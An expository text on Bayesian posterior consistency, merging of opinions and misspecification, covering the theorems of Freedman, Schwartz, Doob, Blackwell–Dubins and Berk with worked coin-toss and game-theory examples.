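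Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, state that the posterior for a coin's bias concentrates around the true value exactly when the prior gives positive probability to every open interval around that value. Statisticians call such a posterior *consistent*. Freedman had shown that the same rule holds whenever an observation can take only finitely many values, as with a die.

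To see why a small probability near the truth is enough, it helps to have a measure of how quickly a hypothesis falls behind. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is the average log-likelihood, per observation, by which the true distribution $q$ beats a hypothesis $h$:

$$D(q \,\|\, h) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{h(x)}.$$

When the true bias is 0.6, the divergence is about 0.0002 for a bias of 0.59 or 0.61, and at least 0.005 for any bias below 0.55 or above 0.65. After 10,000 tosses with 60% heads, the likelihood of any bias between 0.59 and 0.61 is lower than that of the true bias by a factor of at most $e^{2.1}$, while the likelihood of any bias below 0.55 or above 0.65 is lower by a factor of at least $e^{50}$. Even if the prior gave the interval from 0.59 to 0.61 a probability of only one in a billion, the interval's posterior probability would be more than 100 billion times that of all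 biases below 0.55 or above 0.65 combined.

### A truth inside the support that the posterior still misses

When an observation can take infinitely many values, it is no longer enough for the truth to be in the prior's support. Suppose someone tosses a coin that lands heads with probability 1/4 until it comes up heads, writes down how many tosses that took, and repeats this many times. These waiting times follow a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4 and mean 4. The learner sees only the numbers and doesn't know that a coin produced them, so it spreads its prior over all probability distributions on the positive integers.

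In 1963, Freedman constructed a prior for this problem that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution. Yet the posterior converges, almost surely under the true distribution, to the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. The learner becomes certain that the average waiting time is 1⅓ tosses, although the recorded waiting times average 4.

A simpler prior shows how this can happen. It gives half its probability to the wrong geometric distribution, with parameter 3/4. It divides the other half among truncated copies of the true distribution, where copy $N$ gives waiting times above $N$ probability zero and rescales the rest. Two distributions are close here if they give similar probabilities to each of the first several numbers. Copies with large $N$ are therefore arbitrarily close to the truth, so the truth is in the support.

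Let the prior weight of copy $N$ be proportional to $e^{-2^N}$, which shrinks extremely fast. Each waiting time rules out all the copies that stop short of it. After 100 waiting times, the longest is almost always at least 13, and the surviving copies began with a combined weight below $e^{-8000}$. The true distribution makes a typical set of 100 waiting times about $e^{220}$ times as likely as the wrong geometric distribution does, which is far too little to offset such a small prior weight. The imbalance grows as more data arrive. *Nonparametric Bayesian Classification* describes the general danger that the data will have too little influence on the posterior if the prior probability shrinks too quickly in small neighbourhoods of the truth.

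### Schwartz's condition

In the example, each truncated copy looks close to the truth but has an infinite Kullback–Leibler divergence from it, because it gives zero probability to some numbers that can occur. Lorraine Schwartz's 1965 theorem uses this divergence to measure closeness instead. The truth is in the *Kullback–Leibler support* of a prior if, for every $\delta > 0$, the hypotheses whose divergence from the truth is below $\delta$ have positive prior probability.

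Schwartz's theorem concerns independent observations from one fixed distribution. Besides the Kullback–Leibler condition, it requires statistical tests that can distinguish the truth from everything outside a chosen neighbourhood, with error probabilities that go to zero uniformly over those alternatives. If both conditions hold, the posterior probability of the neighbourhood tends to 1, almost surely under the true distribution. Kleijn (2016), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, notes that suitable tests always exist for neighbourhoods like those in the waiting-time example, so the Kullback–Leibler condition is enough there.

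The argument compares how fast probabilities for the data shrink as a ratio to the probability the truth assigns. For hypotheses within divergence $\delta$ of the truth, this ratio shrinks by a factor of roughly $e^{n\delta}$ at most after $n$ observations. These hypotheses have positive combined prior probability for every $\delta > 0$, so the ratio for the learner's overall probability shrinks more slowly than any given exponential rate. The tests ensure that the contribution from hypotheses outside the neighbourhood shrinks at some definite exponential rate, so their posterior probability goes to zero.

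Schwartz's condition is sufficient for consistency but not necessary. Kleijn considers observations spread over an interval of length 1 whose position is unknown. The distributions for any two different positions have infinite divergence, because each can produce values that the other cannot. A prior that spreads its probability smoothly over the positions therefore fails Schwartz's condition, but the posterior is still consistent. The interval must contain every observation, so its left end lies between the largest observation minus 1 and the smallest observation, and this range shrinks to the true position as observations accumulate.

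### Whether such failures happen in practice

Diaconis and Freedman conceded that Freedman had built the 1963 priors "with malice aforethought", and reported the usual Bayesian reply that nobody would use a prior like that. They answered with a prior that a practising statistician had proposed. The task is to estimate a quantity from repeated measurements whose errors have an unknown distribution, symmetric around zero. The quantity gets a normal prior. The error distribution gets a *Dirichlet prior*, a standard prior over unknown distributions, centred on a guess, which here is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails.

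Diaconis and Freedman proved that, for some error distributions with three peaks, the Bayesian estimate ends up a fixed distance from the true value, above or below it with about equal probability. In large samples, the method behaves almost as if the errors had a Cauchy distribution. The ordinary mean or median of the measurements would have converged to the true value. They also argued that the Bayesian estimate is consistent if the error distribution has a single, suitably regular peak.

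Linero (2026) gives a simpler case in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*, after seeing the mistake in work under review. A learner starts with a guess, $H$, at an unknown continuous distribution. It uses a Dirichlet prior centred on $H$, where $\alpha$ sets how many observations the guess counts for. After $N$ observations, the estimate gives weight $\alpha/(\alpha+N)$ to the guess and $N/(\alpha+N)$ to the observed data, so for any fixed $\alpha$ the data eventually dominate.

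Giving $\alpha$ its own prior, as a learner who is unsure about it might do, can also cause trouble. Distributions drawn from a Dirichlet prior are always discrete, so under the model some observations should be exactly equal. Continuous data contain no ties. Within the model, a lack of ties is evidence that $\alpha$ is large, so the estimate of $\alpha$ grows as the data accumulate. Whether it grows faster than $N$ depends on the tail of the prior on $\alpha$.

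| Prior on $\alpha$ | Most probable $\alpha$ after $N$ observations | What the posterior converges to |
|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale $\sigma$ | about $\sigma\sqrt{N}$ | the true distribution |
| Exponential, rate 1 | about $0.47N$ | a mixture: 68% truth, 32% guess |
| Half-Cauchy | about $N^2/4$ | the guess |

All three priors have the truth in their support if $H$ covers the whole range of possible values. Schwartz's theorem doesn't apply to any of them, because the divergence between a discrete distribution and a continuous one is infinite. With the half-Cauchy prior, the learner ends up certain of its original guess whatever the data, even though the prior might look like a modest way to express ignorance about $\alpha$.

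Freedman proved in 1965 that inconsistency is, in one sense, the normal case for problems with infinitely many outcomes. The pairs of a true distribution and a prior that give a consistent posterior form a *meagre* set, the topological counterpart of a set of probability zero. The result covers every possible prior, however strange, so it doesn't show how often the priors statisticians use fail. Kleijn concludes that Bayesian methods need a further condition on the prior, and notes that Schwartz had already found one when Freedman published.

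Consistent priors are also easy to construct for the waiting-time problem. One method, called stick-breaking, divides a stick of length 1 into probabilities. A random fraction of the stick becomes the probability of 1, a random fraction of what remains becomes the probability of 2, and so on. If each fraction is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the posterior is consistent whatever the true distribution. A learner with definite opinions about the first few probabilities can set those almost freely and use stick-breaking for the rest.

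### Doob's theorem

In 1949 Joseph Doob published a theorem about independent observations from one fixed distribution. Under mild technical conditions, every prior gives probability one to some set of hypotheses such that, if any member of the set is true, the posterior almost surely concentrates around it. The theorem does not rule out these failures, because the true hypothesis may lie outside that set.

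These failures don't contradict Doob's theorem, because they all occur within a set of hypotheses to which the learner gives probability zero. The learner who allows biases only up to 0.4 is consistent at every bias it allows, but a true bias of 0.6 falls in that set. Liang takes the extreme case of a learner who is certain of one value. The theorem then guarantees only that the learner will be right if that value is correct. In Doob's theorem, as in Dawid's theorem on calibration, the learner's own probability determines which cases can be neglected.

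We also can't use the theorem to check whether the posterior is consistent at a particular value, or to learn how many values are exceptions, as *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) points out. With a smooth prior over one or two unknown numbers, the exceptions are usually few. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) defends the result as an easy guarantee for many models used in practice, but warns that the set of exceptions can be very large in infinite-dimensional problems, even when the prior seems well chosen.

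### Players who learn about each other

The distinction between having a grain of truth and merely having the truth in the support became important in game theory. Economists asked whether two players who start with different beliefs about each other's strategies would learn to play a *Nash equilibrium* if they played the same game repeatedly. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's.

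Kalai and Lehrer's 1990 working paper assumed that each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give positive probability to the strategy the opponent has actually chosen. It also assumed that each player knows their own payoffs and chooses a best response to their beliefs. They proved that both players will eventually predict the future of the game accurately and play a Nash equilibrium. The published version, *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993), covers any number of players and requires only that their beliefs be compatible with the strategies chosen. Formally, the actual course of play must be absolutely continuous with respect to each player's beliefs.

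The proof starts from the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, which shows that under absolute continuity, each player's forecasts of the whole future of play merge with the true probabilities. Each player then chooses a best response to nearly correct forecasts. Players may still be wrong about how opponents would react to moves that nobody makes, but Kalai and Lehrer showed that the resulting play is nearly the same as in an approximate Nash equilibrium.

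Sandroni (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium*, gives an example in which players reach equilibrium without satisfying the assumption. Two players each get 2 if the first chooses top and the second chooses left, 1 if they choose bottom and right, and nothing otherwise. The first player thinks that the second chooses left with some fixed but unknown probability, and has a uniform prior over it. The second has the same kind of belief about top. Each therefore starts with a probability of one half that the other will choose left or top, respectively. Top and left are the best responses to any probability above one third, so the players choose them in the first round. Seeing this raises both probabilities, so they keep choosing top and left in every later round.

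Each player's probability that the other will make the same choice for the first $T$ rounds is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{2}{3}\times\cdots\times\tfrac{T}{T+1} = \frac{1}{T+1},$$

which tends to zero. Both players therefore give probability zero to the endless repetition that is certain to occur. After 99 rounds, each is 99% sure of the other's next choice but only 50% sure that the other will repeat it in all of the next 100 rounds. Their beliefs merge weakly with the truth, and they have been playing a Nash equilibrium since the first round.

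Later work weakened this assumption. Lehrer and Smorodinsky showed that it is enough for players to give positive probability to suitable neighbourhoods of the truth. Sandroni's condition, *almost absolute continuity*, allows beliefs that violate absolute continuity if a slight change would make them satisfy it. The changed beliefs must give nearly the same short-run forecasts in almost every situation that arises, and the players' strategies must remain nearly best responses to them. If every action a player might choose has at least some fixed positive probability, this condition is necessary and sufficient for beliefs and play to approach a Nash equilibrium over any fixed horizon. Even these weaker conditions require players to put some prior probability near the opponent's actual strategy, which is hard to ensure when the opponent is also learning.

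For independent observations from one fixed source, the main cases compare as follows.

| Condition on the prior | What converges | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Grain of truth | Forecasts of the whole future | The choice between hypotheses that make identical forecasts |
| Finitely many outcomes, truth in the support but with probability zero | The posterior, and forecasts over any fixed horizon | Forecasts of the whole future, which stay at distance 1 |
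| Infinitely many outcomes, truth in the Kullback–Leibler support but with probability zero | The posterior, to the true distribution | Forecasts of the whole future |
| Infinitely many outcomes, truth only in the ordinary support | Nothing for certain | Possibly the posterior, which can settle on a false distribution |
| Truth outside the support, as with biases up to 0.4 and a true bias of 0.6 | The posterior, to 0.4 | Even the forecast of the next toss |

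## Whether Bayesians must agree, and whether agreement means truth

If people can choose their own priors, two scientists could draw opposite conclusions from the same experiment without either making a mistake. The standard reply to this objection is that such differences don't last. In *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, Stewart and Nielsen summarise the reply as the claim that people's initial subjectivity is "of mere transient significance". Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage wrote in 1963 that the merging of initially divergent opinions is "one reason why empirical research is called 'objective'". Savage had already made the same argument from his own convergence result in 1954. In 1982 Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a merging theorem for the sentences of a formal language, which extends the argument to scientific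 theories.

Step by step, the argument runs:

1. People may start with different priors, provided each prior obeys the rules of probability.
2. They see the same evidence, and each of them conditions on it.
3. Their priors are mutually absolutely continuous, so they give probability zero to the same events.
4. Each of them therefore gives probability one to their forecasts merging.
5. Their forecasts will therefore merge.
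6. Opinions that people reach from shared evidence, whatever their priors, are objective.

Nobody disputes the fourth step, which is the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. The theorem also extends from two people to some communities. Stewart and Nielsen describe a result by Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld for communities in which every opinion is a mixture of the same finitely many priors, all mutually absolutely continuous. The distance between any two members' forecasts never exceeds the largest distance between the forecasts from those priors, so the community merges as a whole. A community with a more general set of priors may not merge as a whole.

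The assumption about evidence is strict, because conditioning treats every observation as certain. Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, used Richard Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence to prove that merging still occurs in some important cases, but that lasting disagreement between rational people "can be expected in many other situations". Most critics, though, have instead questioned whether people assign probability zero to the same events.

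### Whether people must agree on what is impossible

Mutual absolute continuity is easy to satisfy when the list of possibilities is finite. If everyone follows Cromwell's rule and gives each possibility some probability, they can't disagree about which ones have probability zero. But there are uncountably many infinite sequences, and every prior gives nearly all of them probability zero. Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, argue that rationality doesn't determine which events people should give probability zero. A rule requiring priors to be absolutely continuous would have to specify a reference measure, and in large spaces there is no measure with respect to which all the others are absolutely continuous.

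A prior that seems neutral can encode a very strong opinion. Suppose someone gives all strings of $n$ coin tosses the same probability, for every $n$. This rules out no finite string, but it amounts to certainty that the coin is fair, with probability zero that the long-run proportion of heads is anything other than one half. Miller and Sanchirico (1996) use this measure in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* to warn against applying intuitions about finite lists to infinite sequences.

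Absolute continuity also has little to do with how strongly people disagree. As Nielsen and Stewart point out, it fails if one person gives an event probability zero and another gives it one in a million, but it can hold if they give the event 1% and 99%.

In 1992 the philosopher John Earman considered a different defence: decisions about which hypotheses get probability zero may "help to define scientific communities", so that an account of scientific inference has to be relative to a community. Nielsen and Stewart reply that this comes close to begging the question. If people must give probability zero to the same hypotheses to count as a scientific community, no study of scientists could find a community whose members differ on this. Shaffer (2008) doubts that any large group has ever shared exactly the same beliefs about what is possible. If none has, he argues, Bayesians must accept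 either that no actual theory has been objectively confirmed or that opinions converge only within small and rather insignificant groups.

Shaffer's conclusion seems too strong for scientists who share a statistical model. If they all treat the tosses of a coin as independent, with an unknown bias, any two priors with positive density at every bias satisfy the theorem's absolute continuity condition. Miller and Sanchirico accept that this condition is reasonable in such cases. But much of the agreement then comes from the shared model. Suppose a newcomer thinks that each toss may depend on the one before, and has a smooth prior over how likely heads is after a head and after a tail. The newcomer gives probability zero to these two chances being exactly equal, while the others are certain that they are, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that this dispute will end.

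### Lasting disagreement as a series of bets

Miller and Sanchirico gave a new proof of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to show how much absolute continuity assumes. Suppose one person is certain that a coin lands heads 60% of the time and another is certain that it lands heads 40% of the time. They bet on each toss, with the second paying the first \$5 for heads and the first paying the second \$5 for tails. Each gives their own side a 60% chance, so each expects to gain \$1 per toss. By the law of large numbers, each is also certain that their average winnings will tend to \$1. They can't both be right, so although they disagree only to a limited extent about each toss, they disagree completely about what can happen in the long run.

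The same method works for any two people whose forecasts fail to merge. Suppose the distance between their forecasts keeps returning to more than some fixed $\varepsilon$. Each time it does, they can find an event that they will be able to check after finitely many more observations, and to which they give probabilities more than $\varepsilon$ apart. Call these probabilities $p$ for the first person and $q$ for the second, with $p > q$. The second person pays the first $(2-p-q)/(p-q)$ dollars if the event happens, and the first pays the second $(p+q)/(p-q)$ dollars if it doesn't. The first person's expected gain is

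$$\frac{p(2-p-q) - (1-p)(p+q)}{p-q} = 1,$$

and the same calculation with $q$ gives the second person an expected gain of 1 as well. If $q$ is the larger, they swap roles.

No payment exceeds $2/\varepsilon$, and the two people settle each bet before making the next, so a version of the law of large numbers applies. If the disagreements continue forever, each person is certain of winning \$1 per bet on average. If the second person thinks that endless disagreement is possible, they give a positive probability to the event that the disagreements continue forever and the second person wins on average. The first person gives this event probability zero, so absolute continuity fails.

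Two people whose priors are mutually absolutely continuous have therefore ruled out every such series of bets in advance. Miller and Sanchirico conclude that most of the agreement the theorem seems to produce comes from this assumption. They also suggest picturing a prior as a branching tree of possible histories, with a forecast of the next observation at each branching point. A learner who conditions uses the forecast at the point events have reached. If two people filled in their trees separately and at random, there would be no reason for their forecasts far along the branches to match. Merging depends on some structure that both people built into their trees, such as the assumption that past tosses are a guide to later ones.

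### Consensus or polarization

Nielsen and Stewart worked out what happens when absolute continuity holds only in part. They assume that any finite data the first person considers possible, the second does too. A standard theorem, the Lebesgue decomposition, then splits the first person's measure $P$ into two parts,

$$P = \delta P_a + (1-\delta)P_s,$$

where $P_a$ is absolutely continuous with respect to the second person's measure $Q$, and $P_s$ and $Q$ are mutually singular. Nielsen and Stewart's *Consensus-or-Polarization Law* states that $P$ gives probability $\delta$ to merging and probability $1-\delta$ to the distance between the two forecasts tending to 1. The first person therefore gives probability zero to every other outcome, such as the distance settling at 0.6 or oscillating forever.

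To see why, imagine that a biased coin chooses $P_a$ with probability $\delta$ and $P_s$ otherwise, and that the chosen measure generates the observations. If the coin chooses $P_a$, both people's forecasts merge with those of $P_a$, and so with each other. If it chooses $P_s$, the first person's forecasts merge with those of $P_s$. But the second person gave probability zero to some event that is certain under $P_s$, and conditioning never raises that probability. The second person's forecasts therefore stay at distance 1 from those of $P_s$, and the distance between the two people's forecasts tends to 1.

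The law also yields a converse to the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. If $P$ assigns probability one to merging with $Q$, then $\delta$ must be 1, which means that $P$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $Q$. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer first proved this in 1994. Defenders of the objectivity argument therefore can't weaken the assumption of absolute continuity if they want people to be certain that their opinions will merge.

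Suppose Emil spreads his prior evenly over every possible bias of a coin. Dora gives 90% to that even prior and 10% to the coin being exactly fair. Emil gives an exactly fair coin probability zero, so $\delta$ is 0.9. Dora gives probability 0.9 to their forecasts merging and 0.1 to the distance tending to 1. Emil's measure is absolutely continuous with respect to Dora's, so he is certain the forecasts will merge.

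Whatever the tosses so far, Dora's forecast is a mixture of Emil's forecast and that of a fair coin. The distance between her forecast and Emil's equals the probability she gives to the coin being exactly fair. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, her odds on a fair coin are

$$\frac{1}{9}\,(n+1)\binom{n}{k}\frac{1}{2^n}.$$

| Tosses | Distance if 50% are heads | Distance if 60% are heads |
|---|---|---|
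| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.000000005 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | below $10^{-80}$ |

If the coin is fair, Emil and Dora end up as far apart as total variation distance allows, but they hardly differ about the next toss. After 520 heads in 1,000 tosses, Emil gives heads a probability of 52.0% and Dora gives it 50.9%, and both figures tend to 50% as the tosses continue. Their opinions merge weakly whatever the bias. They still disagree about whether the long-run proportion of heads is exactly one half, which no finite number of tosses can settle.

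"Polarization" in Nielsen and Stewart's sense can therefore be nearly harmless or serious. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, Ana and Cleo, from the earlier example, also end up at distance 1, but their forecasts for each toss end up 0.2 apart.

### Growing apart on finite evidence

Real disputes involve finite evidence, and people's opinions can move further apart as they see it, even if they are bound to merge eventually. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same conflicting studies of whether it deters crime. Both groups became more convinced of their original views. Ross and Craig Anderson later wrote that no imaginable normative strategy for taking in evidence would produce this result.

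Nielsen and Stewart disagree, and give an example with two polling experts. Candidates 1 and 2 belong to one party, and candidates 3 and 4 to another. Each party holds a primary, and the experts learn that candidates 1 and 3 have won. The table shows each candidate's probability of winning the general election.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | First party wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert, before | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5/12 |
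| First expert, after | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Second expert, before | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 7/12 |
| Second expert, after | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The first expert thinks that the first party has nominated its weaker candidate and its rival the stronger one. The second expert thinks candidate 1 is the strongest of all four. The same news therefore lowers the first expert's probability that the first party will win and raises the second expert's. The gap between them doubles from 1/6 to 1/3.

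Shared evidence has this effect when it counts against a claim for the person who already finds the claim less likely, and in favour of it for the other person. The first person's likelihood ratio must be below 1 (here it is 0.7) and the second person's above 1 (here about 1.43). The total variation distance between the experts' opinions is 1/3 both before and after the primaries, so the experts move apart on this question but not overall.

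Such polarization is limited when the unknown quantity lies on a single scale. Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff proved in 2013 that no shared signal can then move two Bayesians' whole distributions away from each other, one down the scale and the other up. But Danenberg (2026) shows in *Bayesian Polarization* that a shared signal can do this on several scales at once.

In Danenberg's example, two people want to know whether the best policy is liberal or conservative on each of two issues, the economy and immigration. The more liberal person gives probability 3/8 to both best policies being liberal, 1/8 to both being conservative, and 1/4 to each mixed combination. The more conservative person's prior is the mirror image. They then learn only that the mixed combinations are wrong. On each issue, the first person's probability for the liberal policy rises from 62.5% to 75%, while the second's falls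 from 37.5% to 25%. The evidence shows that the same side is right on both issues but not which side, so each person moves further towards the side they already favoured.

This polarization can last through an endless series of signals if none helps to distinguish the two remaining combinations. Like Alice and Bob with Charlie's reports of his coin, the two people come to agree about future signals but not about what produces them.

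This polarization still has limits. In the example, both people raise their probability that both policies should be conservative, the liberal person from 1/8 to 1/4 and the conservative person from 3/8 to 3/4. Danenberg proves that a single signal can push two Bayesians in opposite directions on combinations of this kind as well as on every issue, but that this stronger polarization cannot persist in the limit of an endless series of signals. An even stronger kind, in which one person's whole distribution over the combinations shifts down and the other's shifts up, cannot happen even after a single signal.

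### From "almost surely" to "in fact"

Even if two people give probability zero to exactly the same events, the theorem shows only that each is certain their opinions will merge. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour made a similar complaint about theorems on convergence to the truth. He wrote that such a theorem does not show that a rational Bayesian will become sure of the true hypothesis, but "only tells us that rational Bayesians are certain that he will". Earman called "almost surely" a rug "under which some unpleasant facts are swept".

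Suppose Ana and Ben see tosses that strictly alternate, starting with heads. Each tail cancels the head before it, so after every second toss Ana is back at her prior of 0.5 for the 60% coin and Ben at his prior of 0.1. The distance between their forecasts alternates between 0.4 and 0.46 forever. Both were certain that they would merge, which is consistent with this failure because both gave the sequence probability zero.

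*Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013; "orgulity" means pride) turned this kind of complaint into an objection to Bayesianism itself. Suppose a learner sees a sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and wants to know whether it is periodic, meaning that it repeats one block forever. Any finite string could begin a periodic sequence or a non-periodic one. Belot calls a prior open-minded about this question if, whatever the learner has seen, some continuation would raise the probability of "periodic" to at least one half and another would bring it below one half. A suitable mixture of a fair coin and a list of all the periodic sequences is open-minded.

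An adversary could keep such a learner changing its mind forever by alternating between digits that raise the probability of "periodic" to one half or more and digits that bring it back below one half. Because the learner is open-minded, the adversary can always find such digits. Belot proves that the sequences on which the learner never settles are typical in the topological sense, meaning that all the others form a meagre set. But the learner assigns probability zero to the set of these typical sequences.

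Belot grants that any open-minded method, Bayesian or not, fails on typical sequences, but he objects to the Bayesian's confidence. With a coin of unknown bias, a learner whose prior has every bias in its support has good reason to expect success. With the periodic sequences, the learner is just as certain of success and can't doubt it even slightly without breaking the rules of probability. Belot thinks such a doubt would be "a reasonable epistemological modesty".

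Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018) reply in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that Belot's topological standard defeats itself, because it would require extreme opinions about long-run frequencies. Nielsen and Stewart (2019) give a simple case in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*. The sequences in which the proportion of heads tends to one half form a meagre set, so a rule against giving a meagre set probability one would forbid anyone to be certain that a coin is fair.

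Nielsen and Stewart nevertheless think this reply misses Belot's best argument, which requires only that doubt about one's own success be permissible. They compare it with Bruno de Finetti's lottery, which has one ticket for every whole number. De Finetti thought a rational person could consider the lottery fair, but countable additivity rules this out. The tickets' probabilities must add up to 1, and equal probabilities would add up to zero if each were zero and to infinity otherwise.

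Giving up countable additivity allows for both de Finetti's fair lottery and Belot's modesty. Adam Elga found a prior that isn't countably additive and gives positive probability to failing on a topologically typical set of sequences, and Nielsen and Stewart extended his approach. But in *Deceptive Credences* (2021), Gong, Kadane and colleagues argue that these proposals support priors that can make a learner certain of a false hypothesis, which they don't consider modest. Merging can also fail without countable additivity, so a Bayesian who answers Belot this way loses the general guarantee of agreement that the objectivity argument depends on.

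Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, replies that nobody ever observes an infinite sequence. If a prior gives every finite string a positive probability, then every finite string that begins a sequence on which the learner fails also begins one on which the learner succeeds, so no finite amount of data can show that a learner is on a failing sequence. Huttegger proposes treating two events as the same if the prior gives probability zero to the difference between them. The set of failing sequences, which has prior probability zero, then counts as the empty event, and convergence to the truth holds without exception.

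This reply has some force against Belot's example, but it doesn't answer Glymour's complaint, because which differences are ignored depends on the learner's own prior. Cleo, who is certain that the coin lands heads 40% of the time, gives every finite string a positive probability and every individual infinite sequence probability zero, so her prior meets Huttegger's conditions for the simplest kind of open-minded prior. By his method, we would have to treat "the proportion of heads tends to 0.6" as impossible, because Cleo gives it probability zero. But if the coin does land heads 60% of the time, a few hundred tosses would make this clear to almost anyone who had not ruled it out. Huttegger himself warns against overstating the convergence theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions about the learning situation.

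### Agreement on a falsehood

People whose opinions merge may still be wrong. Suppose Fay and Gus are both certain that a coin lands heads either 20% or 40% of the time. Fay gives the 40% rate a prior probability of 0.9, and Gus gives it 0.1. The coin actually lands heads 60% of the time. Each head doubles their odds in favor of the 40% rate, and each tail multiplies those odds by 3/4. The table shows what happens if 60% of the tosses are heads.

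| Tosses | Fay's probability for the 40% coin | Gus's probability for the 40% coin | Distance between their forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.692 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.9997 | 0.979 | 0.02 |
| 100 | almost 1 | almost 1 | below $10^{-12}$ |

After 100 tosses, Fay and Gus agree almost perfectly about all future tosses, and both give heads on the next toss a probability of 40%. Someone who knew the true bias would make a forecast of all future tosses at distance 1 from both of theirs, the same distance as before the first toss. Fay and Gus would also have agreed on 40% if that had been the true bias, so someone who knew only that they had come to agree on it could not tell whether they were right.

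Agreement and accuracy depend on different conditions. Fay and Gus are certain to agree because their priors give probability zero to the same events. For their forecasts to become accurate, they must also give probability zero only to events whose true probability is zero. They can't check this by comparing their priors. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* notes that no Bayesian can include every possible truth in a prior, even in theory, so a learner can't make sure of it that way either.

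Fay and Gus will keep expecting 40% heads while the coin keeps landing heads 60% of the time, so their settled opinion is wrong by any ordinary standard. This counts against the view, which Charles Sanders Peirce sometimes seems to have held, that truth is just the opinion on which inquirers eventually settle. Cisewski and colleagues make consensus a test of modesty, asking that rival scientific opinions respond to new facts in a way that can resolve disputes, and Fay and Gus would pass it. Adding more people wouldn't help if they all excluded the 60% coin, because they would also converge on 40%.

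## What a learner comes to believe when the truth is excluded

Fay and Gus became certain of a false bias because it predicted the tosses better than the only other bias they allowed. A learner is *misspecified* if its hypothesis set excludes the truth, as theirs did. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions a misspecified learner's posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth.

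### Berk's theorem

"Closest" here means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, $D(q \,\|\, h)$. This is the average amount per observation by which the log-likelihood under the true distribution $q$ exceeds the log-likelihood under a hypothesis $h$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. A log-likelihood difference of one nat means the data are about 2.7 times as probable under $q$ as under $h$.

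The divergence is zero if the hypothesis gives every outcome its true probability, and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the hypothesis excludes an outcome that can occur, so the closest hypothesis can be one whose probabilities are numerically further from the truth. Suppose a machine fails on 1% of days, and a learner considers only two possibilities, that it never fails or that it fails on 30% of days. The first failure rules out "never", and the learner becomes certain of 30%.

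For a finite list of hypotheses, the proof takes a few lines. Suppose the observations are independent draws from $q$, and every hypothesis also treats them as independent draws from one fixed distribution. After $n$ observations, the log-odds between hypotheses $h_1$ and $h_2$ are

$$\ln\frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{h_1(x_i)}{h_2(x_i)}.$$

By the law of large numbers, the average term in the sum tends to $D(q\,\|\,h_2) - D(q\,\|\,h_1)$, almost surely under $q$. If $h_1$ has the smaller divergence and a positive prior, the sum grows without limit and eventually outweighs any prior odds. The posterior probability of every hypothesis except the closest therefore goes to zero. This result requires at least one hypothesis with a positive prior to have a finite divergence, since otherwise the data would eventually rule out the whole list.

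Infinite hypothesis sets need further conditions. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) also assume independent observations and a finite smallest divergence. They require the prior to put enough probability on hypotheses nearly as close to the truth as the closest one. They also limit how rich the hypothesis set can be, so that poor hypotheses can't keep substantial posterior probability just because there are so many that a few fit the data by chance. These requirements resemble the two in Schwartz's theorem, with the closest hypothesis in place of the truth.

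### Near-certainty in a false hypothesis

Suppose a coin has a bias of 0.6, and a learner allows only 0.3 and 0.75, with equal prior probabilities. The divergences are

$$D(0.6\,\|\,0.3) = 0.6\ln\tfrac{0.6}{0.3} + 0.4\ln\tfrac{0.4}{0.7} \approx 0.192,$$
$$D(0.6\,\|\,0.75) = 0.6\ln\tfrac{0.6}{0.75} + 0.4\ln\tfrac{0.4}{0.25} \approx 0.054.$$

On average, each toss adds the difference, 0.138 nats, to the log-odds in favour of 0.75. After 100 tosses the expected log-odds are about 13.8, equivalent to odds of nearly a million to one in favour of a false hypothesis.

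The odds on a particular run of tosses depend heavily on luck, as the table shows.

| Heads in 100 tosses | Odds on 0.75 against 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1 to 290 |
| 55 | 58 to 1 |
| 60 | 980,000 to 1 |
| 65 | 16 billion to 1 |

The learner favours 0.3 after 100 tosses if 52 or fewer land heads, which has a 6% chance of happening. After 1,000 tosses, the chance that it favours 0.3 falls to a few in a million.

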